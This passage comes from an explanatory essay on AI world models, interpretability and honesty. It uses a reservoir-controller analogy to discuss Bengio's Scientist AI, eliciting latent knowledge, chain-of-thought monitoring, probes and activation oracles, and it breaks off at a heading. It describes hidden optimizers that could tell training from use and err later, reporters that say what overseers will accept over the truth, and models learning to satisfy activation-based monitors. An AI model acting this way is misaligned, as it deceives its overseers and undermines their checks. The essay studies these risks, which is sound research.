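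A second objection is that rarity among random networks is weak evidence of what training will find. Networks that forecast rain well are also astronomically rare among random networks, yet training routinely finds one. Bengio illustrated the rarity argument with Go. If only one move in a hundred is good and a player needs a hundred good moves, random play has a $10^{-200}$ chance of success. Go programs win because training rewards them for winning, and Bengio argues that consequence-invariant training provides no such guidance towards harm.

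However, training can also produce abilities that it never rewards. A network trained only to predict expert moves plays Go far better than chance, because the experts were trying to win. For the Predictor to become dangerous in a similar way, learning to predict accurately would also have to teach it to underestimate harm. There is no obvious reason to expect this in general, but dam owners do play down risks, and the Predictor might pick up that habit if contextualization is imperfect. If training raised the frequency of each of the ten underestimates in the earlier example from 1% to 50%, $C_{\text{bad}}$ would be about $10^{17}$ and the bound about 1 in 1,000. The safety case therefore depends on how training searches among possible Predictors, which counting them can't settle. Bengio and colleagues usefully suggest comparing Predictors with similar losses to check whether anything the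 training algorithm responds to, such as gradient size, distinguishes the dangerous ones.

A system trained on fixed data may not be able to compete with agents that experiment and learn from the results. Bengio and colleagues respond that the scaffold or human researchers can run searches, use tools and collect new data, while the Predictor only evaluates what they find. They also argue that contextualization adds information to the training data without removing any, so a good Predictor could in principle do anything an ordinary next-word predictor can. But they haven't tested this, and today's best agents also rely on reinforcement learning from the outcomes of their actions, which the Predictor's training excludes.

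Falling behind would affect safety as well as sales. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so a Predictor that lagged behind the best agents could not safely supervise them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". It gives reasons why honesty might serve both, but it doesn't show that giving up reinforcement learning has no drawbacks.

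### Experiments so far

LawZero does not appear to have published test results for a trained Predictor. The only experimental paper on LawZero's *Research* page tests ordinary language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers switched off some of a model's internal activations, or added random noise to them, while it read one sentence. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could detect and locate the disturbance easily, often with perfect accuracy.

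The result is relevant to the worry about inner optimizers because developers have used the first kind of disturbance, dropout, during training. A model that can detect dropout might therefore be able to tell training from use, regardless of its input text. A hidden optimizer with that ability could answer accurately during training and err later. The experiment doesn't show that any model does this, and none of the tested models was a Scientist AI.

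Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data to see whether it becomes more accurate and safer than the original. The full design would train a Predictor from scratch. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. In November, Be Giant said researchers were still building the system.

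## Whether a separate world model is easier to inspect

Separating a system's world model from its decision policy doesn't automatically make the system easy to inspect. The Scientist AI's Predictor would never act, but it would still be a large neural network, and people couldn't see how it reached its answers. How much the separation helps depends on what the inspector wants to find out.

Suppose the reservoir controller opens the gate on a clear evening. An inspector would want to know what it predicted, whether it opened the gate because of that prediction, and what goal the action served. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The controller may predict a storm but open the gate because training left it with a habit of doing so every Friday, whatever the forecast. Or it may act on its forecast of a storm, but only to keep the gauge reading low.

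### The case for a separate model

The inspector can find all of this out easily with the simple planner. They can read its forecast and table of losses, then change the forecast and rerun the calculation to see whether the choice changes.

This argument assumes that people can read the world model, that the model and the goal determine the choice, and that people can read the goal. Any of these assumptions can be false for a system with separate modules. The first is false for MuZero and the JEPA planners, because their models predict lists of numbers with no agreed meaning. DreamerV3 can turn its embeddings back into pictures, so a person can watch a forecast, but the Pong experiments showed that such pictures can easily leave out the ball. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts "opaque latent states" with world models written in ordinary computer code,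 which are the best candidates for a readable model.

### World models written as programs

A program for the reservoir might include these lines:

```
def next_level(level, rain, gate, town_use):
    if gate == "open":
        level = level - 3
    return level + rain - town_use
```

A hydrologist could see in a minute that the program ignores melting snow, and could add a line to fix it.

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, had a language model write such programs from experience. Their agent first explores at random and records what happens. GPT-4 then writes one Python function that predicts the next state and another that computes the reward. The system runs both on the recorded experience and sends any mistakes back to GPT-4, for up to 50 rounds of corrections. A standard planner uses the finished program to choose actions.

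In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, the agent used its first 50 actions to write a program that worked as a model of the game. The model also worked on levels with more boxes. Writing it cost about $15. A language model that chose each move directly solved only 15% of basic levels. GPT-4 had probably read about Sokoban in training, which must have helped. The agent failed on levels with five or more boxes, but Tang and colleagues attribute this to the planner rather than the program.

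WorldCoder needs a world without chance or hidden facts, which arrives as a tidy list of objects and their positions. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, relax some of these conditions by replacing the single program with hundreds of small ones. Each covers one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". The system treats each program $i$ as a probability distribution $p_i$ and combines them by

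$$p(o' \mid h, a) \propto \prod_i p_i(o' \mid h, a)^{\theta_i}.$$

The weights $\theta_i$ come from fitting the recorded experience, and the system deletes programs with very low weights.

For the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World produced more than 4,000 lines of code from a demonstration of under 1,000 frames. WorldCoder's model of the same game had fewer than 100 lines, let the player fly around the map, and included bullets that aren't in the game. A planner using PoE-World's model collected the first key. No other method in the comparison did, including a standard reinforcement learning agent after 20 million steps. In Pong, the planner still lost by about 12 points, whereas the standard agent won by 17 after 20 million steps.

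Longer models are also harder to read. Suppose one small program gives a flood a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.4. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the combined probability is 0.77. With weights of 0.5 and 2, it is 0.47. An inspector who understands both programs may still have to run the system to learn the combined probability. But running it is easy, and each program can still be corrected.

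Both systems depend on something else to turn the world into symbols. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adjust their object detector by hand for each Atari game, so they tested only two. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) leaves worlds made of pixels to learned models. In *Code World Model* (2026), code governs what happens in a visual world and a learned video model draws it, so an inspector could read the rules but not the video model.

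A program can also be too optimistic. If several programs fit the evidence, WorldCoder prefers one in which the agent can reach its goal. This makes the agent explore, because it tries the route the program predicts and learns from the result. But the goal then influences the world model, so the design gives up some separation by training signal. At the reservoir, such a program might wrongly predict that some gate setting never risks a flood or a shortage, and an inspector would have to spot the error before the planner tried that setting.

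### Readable programs that are wrong

Li and colleagues point out that people can inspect, replay and verify a program independently of the language model that wrote it. This is useful because a program can pass basic checks and still contain mistakes. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), all 134 programs that language models had written for games passed basic checks, but only 28 matched the reference model's structure exactly. The usual mistake was adding structure that didn't belong. Two valid programs can also describe quite different worlds. On a set of open-ended situations, 10 of 11 programs by Claude models included chance, compared with 1 of 11 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

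Testing a program's predictions can miss the error that matters most. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studied programs that language models wrote from a game's rules and records of random play. A program passed if it predicted every recorded move correctly. This worked well for Connect Four, where a planner using such a program beat the language model itself 29 games to 1.

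Aguilar Martín then left one tiebreak rule out of the instructions for another game. The rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without the rule passed the test with 100% accuracy and was right about more than 98% of the positions considered by the planner using it. Yet the planner won only 40% of its games against an opponent with the true rules, compared with about 50% expected in an even match. More examples didn't help, because the language models translated the rules they received and didn't infer the missing one.

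If a rule matters in a fraction $r$ of random games, the chance that it matters in none of $N$ random test games is $(1-r)^N$. If ice jams a gate on one night in 1,000, a test on 1,000 ordinary nights has a 37% chance of including no jam. Tests work better when they include the actions the planner would choose. In a small game built for the purpose, a program with a faulty belief function passed a test on 2,000 random games and then lost every match. Replacing one of those games with one played by a trusted planner exposed the fault.

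Reading the code can also catch such errors, but people notice a wrong line more easily than a missing one. They can search the program for a hazard they know about, such as ice, but not for one they haven't thought of, which was the problem with the dam upstream.

### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether accurate predictions show that a network has learned how the world works. The researchers trained a network of 109 million parameters to predict orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

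Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers trained the network further to predict these forces, and then used software that searches for a formula to fit its answers. The formulas were nonsense, and each of five samples of solar systems produced a different one. In one of them, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

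This network learned only to predict and never received rewards for its choices. So training a world model purely for accuracy doesn't ensure that it contains the quantities an inspector will look for. A river model could forecast tomorrow's level very well without any consistent estimate of how much water is coming down the valley, and it might then fail when the town raised the dam.

The experiment leaves open whether networks can learn physical laws. This network was trained to predict orbits from earlier positions, which doesn't require calculating a force. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network recovered the law of gravity after its designers built in Newton's laws of motion. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the law didn't emerge in the newer experiment. Until researchers know why, predictive accuracy is weak evidence that a model will stay accurate under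 new conditions.

### Whether the model drives the choice

An inspector who can read the world model still has to establish that the system used it. This is simple in WorldCoder, because the planner chooses actions by running the world model, which is a program, apart from a random action 5% of the time. MuZero also relies heavily on its learned policy prior and value function, so much of what determines its moves is outside its model of the game's dynamics. DreamerV3's policy acts without a rollout, so a picture of what its world model predicts may have little to do with a particular action.

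The link is weakest when a language model makes the decision and consulting the world model is optional. Kumar and colleagues cite experiments by Qian and colleagues in which agents had access to a perfect simulator. The agents often didn't use it when it would have helped, or misused its results. Forcing them to use it sometimes made their performance worse.

Kumar and colleagues propose a world model that also answers questions about the present. In a simulated house, the agent can query the location of a mug and get a list of cupboards ranked by probability. This improved the agents' performance, and an inspector could run the same query. But the language model still decides when to query the world model and how to use the answer. A record of its queries would be useful for showing what information it had, but would not show why it acted.

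### Finding plans inside an end-to-end policy

Separation makes inspection easier only if researchers can learn more from a separate world model than from a policy without one. Their usual tool for inspecting such a policy is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds where the same kind of classifier fails on the raw input, the activations probably contain that fact in an accessible form.

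An early success was Othello-GPT, a network that a team led by Kenneth Li trained only to continue records of the board game Othello. The team could use probes to recover the positions of the discs from the network's activations, and editing those activations changed the moves it predicted. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked much better when trained to classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. Inspectors can therefore miss information that a network represents if they look for it in the wrong terms.

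Researchers can find a world model inside a network but be wrong about how the network uses it. When Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello network further to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, yet the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the true one. The network seemed to have recovered only as much of the board as it needed to pick a legal move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, went further and looked for plans. Their agent plays Sokoban on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes. It is *model-free*, meaning that its designers gave it no world model or search procedure, and it learned by reinforcement from 250 million steps of play. The researchers trained a probe to predict, from a square's activations alone, whether the agent would later step onto that square and from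 which direction, and whether it would push a box off it and which way.

The probes did far better than the same classifiers given the picture of the board. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the agent sometimes dropped a blocked route for a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, its plans improved.

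To test whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers edited them. They designed levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They repeated this in each of the network's three layers, using random patterns of similar size as a comparison.

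| Edited plan | Success with the probes' patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

This is strong evidence that an end-to-end policy can predict the results of its actions and use those predictions to choose between them. It is therefore hard to divide systems simply into planners with models and policies without them. The plans also became readable during training at about the same time as the policy began to benefit from extra thinking time.

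This took a good deal of work and luck. The researchers had to guess which concepts the agent used, and they knew where to look because the network's layout matched the board square by square. They found signs of planning in one other game and in one other type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Inspecting WorldCoder's Sokoban program requires no such guessing or searching. However, WorldCoder can't match strong players, while agents of the type that Bush and colleagues studied have outperformed MuZero at Sokoban.

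### Changing what a search is for

If an end-to-end policy contains a search process, people might be able to change its goal without retraining it, as they can with a planner. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed this in 2022 under the name "retarget the search". Researchers would find the search inside the network, find where it takes in its target, and replace that target with the network's own representation of what people want.

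Bush and colleagues have reached roughly the first of these steps, in a small game. Their edits changed the agent's route but not its goal: in every successful trial, it still pushed all the boxes onto the targets. They didn't find a part of the network that stores the goal. There may not be one, since an agent that has only had one task doesn't need to store its goal separately from the way it searches.

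The last step could be the hardest. An engineer who wanted the controller to protect fish would have to find the network's internal representation of fish, which may not exist if representing fish never helped the policy during training. A separate world model can also leave out fish, as the MuZero example showed, but if the model is a program, engineers can at least check whether it includes fish and add them if it doesn't.

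### Beliefs and goals in plain text

When a policy uses a language model, reading what it writes is an easier way to inspect it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make an ambitious case for this approach in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They define a *language agent* as a program that repeatedly calls a language model and keeps files of sentences that serve as its beliefs, desires and plans. A language agent running the reservoir might store the belief "heavy rain is likely tonight", the desire "protect the town from floods" and the plan "open the gate at eight".

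Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is a simulated village whose inhabitants each have a written backstory and a growing record of experiences. The program selects important memories and passes them to the language model, which writes a plan for the next day. An observer can explain the characters' actions by their beliefs and desires, as people explain one another's actions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast this with Gato, a single network that handles text, images and games without any such written records. They think language agents should lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI by about a factor of ten, partly because the design of these agents makes them easier to interpret.

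The sentences in the files may not determine the system's actions. In a contrived case, the code could store the opposite of every task and reverse it before use, so the files would mislead anyone who took them literally. That is fairly harmless, because anyone who read the code would find the reversal. The language model at the centre is a bigger problem, because it may use information in its weights that it never writes down, or interpret "protect the town" differently from the people who wrote it. Nobody can tell whether either is happening by reading the files, because an opaque network interprets them.

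Inspectors can test whether a sentence in the world model caused a decision by editing the sentence. They could change "heavy rain is likely" to "heavy rain is unlikely", leave everything else alone and see whether the gate still opens. If it does, the sentence wasn't the reason. If the gate stays closed, that would show only that the sentence was one of the causes. Bush and colleagues carried out the same kind of experiment, but this one needs no probes.

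Many current agents have no separate files for beliefs and goals but write out their reasoning before they act, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. This text is the closest thing an end-to-end policy has to an explicit world model. A second language model can read it and block a dangerous action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in such monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and that developers' decisions could weaken it. The design of these models doesn't force decisions to depend on the written reasoning, and the rewards that shape the decisions can also shape the reasoning.

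By late 2026, evidence supported the warning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute has tracked the properties that make monitoring possible while testing leading models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2 December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of those properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Monitoring remains central to oversight, and the institute's researchers consider it increasingly critical because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended.

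This also affects language agents with belief files, because the same kinds of model write and read the sentences in those files. A planner that runs a program is less affected, because people can still inspect its calculation even if the language model that wrote the program becomes harder to understand.

### What separation lets an inspector find out

Separation helps most when an inspector wants to check whether a choice depends on an expectation. If a known procedure computes the choice from the model and the goal alone, the inspector can change a forecast and calculate what the system would have done. With an end-to-end policy, even a successful experiment such as the Sokoban one gives evidence of this dependence only for particular concepts in particular situations. The advantage disappears if a learned policy makes the final choice, as in DreamerV3, or if a language model can choose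 without using the forecast.

Separating the world model from the policy does less to reveal what the system expects. People can read a world model if it is a program or if it answers questions in words, but separation doesn't guarantee either. At present, programs work for games and other worlds described in symbols, and someone still has to check them for missing rules. If a controller receives data about a river from cameras and gauges, part of its world model would probably still be a neural network, and people would need probes to inspect it, as with any other network.

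An inspector who wants to know what a planner is trying to achieve can look at the objective it uses to choose between plans. That objective could be a table of losses, a short reward function in Python, or a learned value function as opaque as any policy. Separation therefore reveals the system's goal only if people can read both the objective and the part of the world model it refers to. No comparable method exists for end-to-end policies. The Sokoban researchers could read and redirect their agent's plans, but they had to rely on its training and behaviour to know what the plans were for.

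## Whether a separate world model gives honest answers

An inspector who can't read a world model could ask it questions instead, such as whether the reservoir is about to overflow. That helps only if the answers are honest, and separating the model from the planner doesn't make them honest. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, analyse a system that already has separate parts. A predictor forecasts what the sensors will show after a series of actions, a planner searches for actions whose forecasts look good to people, and a *reporter* answers people's questions. Their system guards a diamond in a vault, but whether the reporter answers honestly matters at the reservoir too.

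### A gauge that reads low

The reservoir's predictor forecasts the gauge reading from past instrument readings and a gate schedule. Engineers rate the forecasts, and the planner picks the schedule whose forecast they rate highest. Suppose the gauge sits in a small well connected to the reservoir by a thin pipe. One schedule opens the gate in sharp bursts that stir up silt and block the pipe. The gauge then stays at a safe 7 metres while the reservoir rises to 11, a metre above the level at which the town floods. The predictor forecasts a reading of 7, and the planner chooses this schedule.

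The forecast was correct. To make it, the predictor had to represent the fact that the pipe would block. It also had to track the water to forecast what the gauge would show after the pipe cleared. Its internal state therefore reflects a level of 11 metres, which is a latent variable for the engineers. The problem of getting the system to report such facts is called *eliciting latent knowledge*.

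The simplest approach is to add the reporter as a second output that draws on the predictor's internal state. The engineers train it on ordinary schedules, where they know the right answers, and hope that it also answers correctly when they don't. But two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. A *direct translator* finds the water level in the predictor's internal state and puts it into words. An *evaluation simulator* works out what the engineers would conclude from the predicted readings, and gives that as its answer. (Christiano and colleagues call it the human simulator.)

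| Situation | Water | Gauge | Direct translator | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry night | 7 metres | 7 metres | "Below 10" | "Below 10" |
| Flood with a working gauge | 11 metres | 11 metres | "Above 10" | "Above 10" |
| Flood with a blocked pipe | 11 metres | 7 metres | "Above 10" | "Below 10" |

With the pipe blocked, the evaluation simulator answers "below 10" although the system's own best estimate is 11 metres, so the answer is neither truthful nor honest. If the predictor had missed the blockage, the same answer would have been an honest mistake. An evaluation simulator is also useless as a check on the planner, because it gives a reassuring answer about any schedule that fools the engineers.

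### Looking for a training method that works

Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a better method as a game. One player proposes a way to train the reporter, and the other describes a possible world in which that training would produce an evaluation simulator. A single plausible failure defeats the proposal, so their counterexamples show what could happen but give little evidence of how often it would. For simplicity, they suppose that the predictor and the engineers each reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The direct translator converts values in the predictor's network into values in the engineers' network. The evaluation simulator feeds the predicted readings into the engineers' network and reports the result.

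The first group of ideas improves the training data. A skilled operator could invent schedules that fool other engineers and then label the results correctly, since the operator knows which trick each schedule uses. Training on these labels penalises a reporter that imitates a casual observer, but not one that imitates a thorough observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. The second reporter would still miss a schedule that produces a false gauge reading through physics that no engineer understands.

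AI assistants could teach the engineers more physics, but the predictor might learn facts about rivers during training much faster than any assistant could explain them. An assistant able to explain everything in the predictor might then take far more computing power to train than the predictor itself, and Christiano and colleagues want a method that requires little extra.

A more speculative proposal is to skip the explanations and search directly for the changes to the engineers' network that would let them predict best. The engineers would then label the data using the improved network. In the worst case, the best network for prediction contains nothing that corresponds to "water level", so the engineers can't use it to answer the question they care about. Christiano and colleagues call this an *ontology mismatch*.

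They therefore turn to penalties based on how a reporter works, because if two reporters give the same answers throughout training, those answers alone can't favour the direct translator.

| Penalise a reporter if it | Why this might favour direct translation | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Is complex | An evaluation simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translating from a very large predictor could be even more complex |
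| Takes a lot of computation | A direct translator can reuse the predictor's work | Human reasoning about the training cases may be cheap to imitate |
| Uses late stages of the predictor's calculation | An evaluation simulator needs the final predicted readings | What people will believe may be clear before what is true |
| Works with many different predictors | An evaluation simulator needs only the readings, which any predictor supplies | It could check for the expected predictor and give nonsense with any other |
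| Gives answers that don't fit together across cases | An evaluation simulator treats each case in isolation | It could learn to tell stories that pass every check people can apply |

The counterexample about late stages is the least obvious. Suppose the pipe blocks on Monday and heavy rain may come on Wednesday. Once the predictor has computed Monday's events, a reporter can work out that the engineers will see a reading of 7 all week, but not yet whether the water will rise. A penalty for answering late would therefore favour a reporter that answers "below 10" as soon as it can determine that the engineers will believe it.

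Checking for consistency looks more promising. The engineers could compare two nearly identical nights, one with a visible blockage in a pipe and one with a hidden one. A reporter that mentions high water only on the night with the visible blockage is probably simulating the engineers. Christiano and colleagues think some check of this kind might make direct translation the easiest way to pass, and they consider their own counterexample to this approach far from conclusive. At the time, Christiano thought there was about an even chance that some method would work in every case.

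### When the evaluator can be wrong

If the engineers ever make mistakes in their labels, an evaluation simulator copies them and scores better than a direct translator. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this observation into a theorem and add a second one for training without mistakes. They use causal influence diagrams, the graphs that also help to analyse reward tampering. For the reservoir, the diagram might look like this:

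```
true level ──► gauge reading ──► engineers' best guess ──► reward
    │                │                                       ▲
    │                ▼                                       │
    └──────────► what the system observes ──► answer ────────┘
```

No arrow runs directly from the true level to the reward, because engineers can't reward an answer for matching something they don't observe. They give a reward of 1 if the answer matches their own best guess and 0 otherwise. Let $Y$ be the true level, $E$ the engineers' guess and $o$ everything the system observes. The honest answer and the answer with the highest expected reward are

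$$\arg\max_y P(Y=y \mid o) \quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_y P(E=y \mid o).$$

Strictly, whether an answer is honest depends on the probabilities in the system's own model. Friedl and colleagues call a system *robustly capable* if its choices are optimal under every condition in a given set. They rely on an earlier result that a system must have a nearly correct model if it performs optimally under enough different conditions. The probabilities in such a system's model are therefore close to the true ones.

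Their first theorem covers *learnable mistakes*, where the two answers differ on some training cases. Suppose training includes some icy nights. When the gauge reads low on those nights, the water is actually above 10 metres 80% of the time, but the engineers trust the gauge and accept "below 10" 95% of the time. That answer scores 0.95 on average, while the honest answer scores 0.05, so every robustly capable system will give the dishonest answer. Random errors do less harm because the honest answer can still score higher. If the engineers knew the true level but marked 5% of answers wrongly by accident, "above 10" would score 0.77 and "below 10" would score 0.23.

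According to the second theorem, training only on cases that the engineers can judge correctly doesn't guarantee an honest system if they would make mistakes under some condition outside the training set. Rewarding true answers does reward honesty within the training cases, because a system maximizes its expected reward there by giving its best guess.

The proof compares two goals, "say what is true" and "say what the engineers will accept". They require the same answers on the training cases, so training is *ambiguous* between them, but they require different answers when the pipe blocks. A system that pursues the engineers' approval everywhere would be optimal throughout training, so a training method that selects only for optimal performance in training may produce it.

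### What the theorems leave open

The second theorem shows only that training *may* produce an evaluation simulator, and it may do so rarely. The proof relies mostly on the assumption of indifference, since a method with no tendency to choose honest systems over others that score equally well obviously can't guarantee an honest one. The useful implication for data collection is that improving the labels from 99% to 100% accuracy removes the pressure towards simulation described by the first theorem, but can't by itself rule simulation out.

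Friedl and colleagues' result concerns feedback that depends only on behaviour. Even with such feedback, the training process may favour one kind of system. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, so if direct translation were simpler than simulation, ordinary training might usually find it. But Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know, so a helpful tendency provides no guarantee until somebody has good evidence that it exists. The 2021 counterexample about large predictors is a reason to doubt that training favours direct translation.

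Developers could also get around the theorem by looking inside the system and using what they find as feedback, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work. Or they could train on more of the difficult cases. For example, a diver could measure the water on nights when the pipe is blocked, and the engineers could then penalise a reporter that trusted the gauge. This would rule out a reporter that simulates engineers who are fooled by blocked pipes, but not one that simulates engineers who are fooled by something the diver never encounters.

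Harris and colleagues try to use a system's tendency to satisfy its evaluator. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator, and in use the prompt describes a better evaluator than any the system trained with. They tested this by asking a language model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward for agreeing was often large even when the user was wrong. After ordinary training, the model accepted 47.9% of wrong answers. When the training prompts described how suggestible the evaluator was and the test prompts described a strict evaluator, it accepted 21.6%.

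That average covers nine training runs. The model learned to respond strongly to the description in six of them and failed to in the other three. The task is also far easier than the reservoir problem, since anyone can check a one-digit sum. For the blocked pipe, the prompt would have to describe an evaluator who knows the true level, and nothing in training would show whether the model had interpreted that description as intended.

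Friedl and colleagues leave out some difficulties by assuming that the developers and the system share the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. Their theorems therefore hold even without an ontology mismatch. Their first theorem also assumes that an answer affects only the reward, but at the reservoir people would open or close the gate based on the answer.

### The Scientist AI's answer

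Friedl and colleagues say that their results apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI as well as to agents. Bengio and colleagues, in their July 2026 paper on the Scientist AI, respond to the problem that Christiano and colleagues posed, though they don't discuss the theorems. (Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both 2026 papers.)

Their Predictor treats a fact and someone's claim about it as separate questions. It would fail in the way Christiano and colleagues feared if, when asked about the water, it answered with what an inspector would report.

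Bengio and colleagues expect training to prevent this because the Explainer has to state its latent variables in words, and the training loss penalises inconsistent probabilities. Suppose the records show a steady gauge but wet marks high on the bank. If the statement "the water is above 10 metres" secretly meant "an inspector would say so", it would explain the marks badly. Bengio and colleagues argue that such hidden meanings also make a model of the data longer, which counts against them.

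These arguments closely resemble two of the 2021 penalties, on complexity and inconsistency, and the same counterexamples apply. A translation into human terms might be very long, and a system might tell consistent stories that aren't true. Bengio and colleagues can reasonably reply that they are arguing about what training is likely to produce, not claiming that it works in every case. They also propose tests, such as pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about someone's claim. Those two questions should get very different answers for the old dams whose owners nearly always call them sound.

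They concede that they haven't fully solved the problem. The network might contain beliefs that never appear in the Explainer's statements because no sentence expresses them. They say their safety argument doesn't need a complete solution because it relies on coordinated errors being rare. That argument addresses deliberate deception better than the case where the system can't put a single important fact about a pipe into words.

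The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. In the theorems about evaluators, someone's verdict on an answer determines its reward, but nobody grades the Scientist AI's answers about hidden facts. Bengio and colleagues instead require a training loss that is zero only for the posterior. If a direct translator and an evaluation simulator disagree about the water, at most one of them can match the posterior, so the loss can't be zero for both.

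However, this loss is a requirement for a future design. In practice, LawZero would train on a fixed set of records, and two Predictors might fit all of them equally well but disagree about the level behind a blocked pipe. If nothing else in training distinguished them, a more general result by Friedl and colleagues about ambiguous goals would apply. The posterior also gives the right answer only if "the water is above 10 metres" refers to the water. Friedl and colleagues assume that it does, but LawZero still has to achieve this. The theorems rule out only certainty, which Bengio and colleagues don't promise.

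### Reading beliefs from activations

Researchers have been testing whether they can read a system's beliefs from its internal activations instead of relying on its answers. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a favourable result for an artificial version of the reservoir problem. Language models read sequences of symbols produced by a process whose state was hidden from them. For such a process, researchers can calculate the exact probability that an ideal observer would give each hidden state. At the best layer, linear probes on the models' activations accounted for between 83% and 99% of the variation in these probabilities. But a probe trained on one process worked poorly on a dissimilar one, so a probe fitted to one river might fail on another.

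Probes face a harder test when a model conceals what it knows. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), researchers prompted the nine-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 to deceive, and decoded the concealed answer from its activations with 85% accuracy. Accuracy was 25–32% on questions whose answers the model didn't know, which served as the baseline. Ten labelled questions were enough to reach 82%. The information was clearest in the middle of the network and faded towards the output, so an inspector who looked only at the last layers would have found little.

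Information that a model fails to report is often easier to recover than this. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small language model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered yes every time. An internal probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The model's own output also separated them, though less well (0.89). The model always scored "yes" above "no", but usually by more when the conclusion was valid. Shifting the threshold between the two answers by a fixed amount raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

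In a larger model from the same family, the probe beat the output scores by only 0.008. Villuri and colleagues conclude that much of the "hidden knowledge" in earlier studies was probably available in the outputs. They cite a 2025 study of factual questions that found a 40% relative gap between what researchers could get from a model's internal states and from its output probabilities. The size of the gap may therefore depend on the task. In a maze task too long for the small model to follow, the probe scored only 0.58, which suggests that there was little knowledge to find.

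All these probes need examples for which the researchers already know the truth, so the ambiguity between truth and evaluation can return. The reservoir's predictor must represent the gauge reading to forecast it. If engineers train a probe for "high water" only on nights when the gauge works, the probe may detect the gauge reading instead of the water level. The engineers could distinguish the two by adding nights when the pipe was blocked and a diver measured the level, and the result with ten labelled questions suggests that a few such nights might be enough. They would still have to assume that the network represents the level in the same way when the gauge fails for a reason they haven't seen.

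Other methods produce descriptions in words. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains "explainer" models to answer questions about what a target model's activations represent and how they affect its output. The explainers learn from the results of other interpretability methods, so they don't depend on people's judgements of what sounds right. A similar tool, the *activation oracle*, is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), about half of the free-text answers in one evaluation were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines a more worrying failure, in which fine-tuning leaves an oracle with a blind spot for a particular concept.

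*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no labelled answers. One language model turns an activation into a description, another turns the description back into an activation, and the researchers train the two together. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, the descriptions indicated that Anthropic's Claude had registered that it was being evaluated. The article also says that descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer examined. If the second model can rebuild an activation from a description, that is good evidence that the description carries information, but weaker evidence that each sentence in it is true.

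Methods like these could help find the beliefs that Bengio and colleagues admit their Explainer may miss, but developers would have to be careful about using them in training. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* also raises the concern that if developers reward a model for activations that look harmless, the model may learn to satisfy the method that reads them. The model could then simulate that method as it would any other evaluator.

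### Which causes of dishonesty remain

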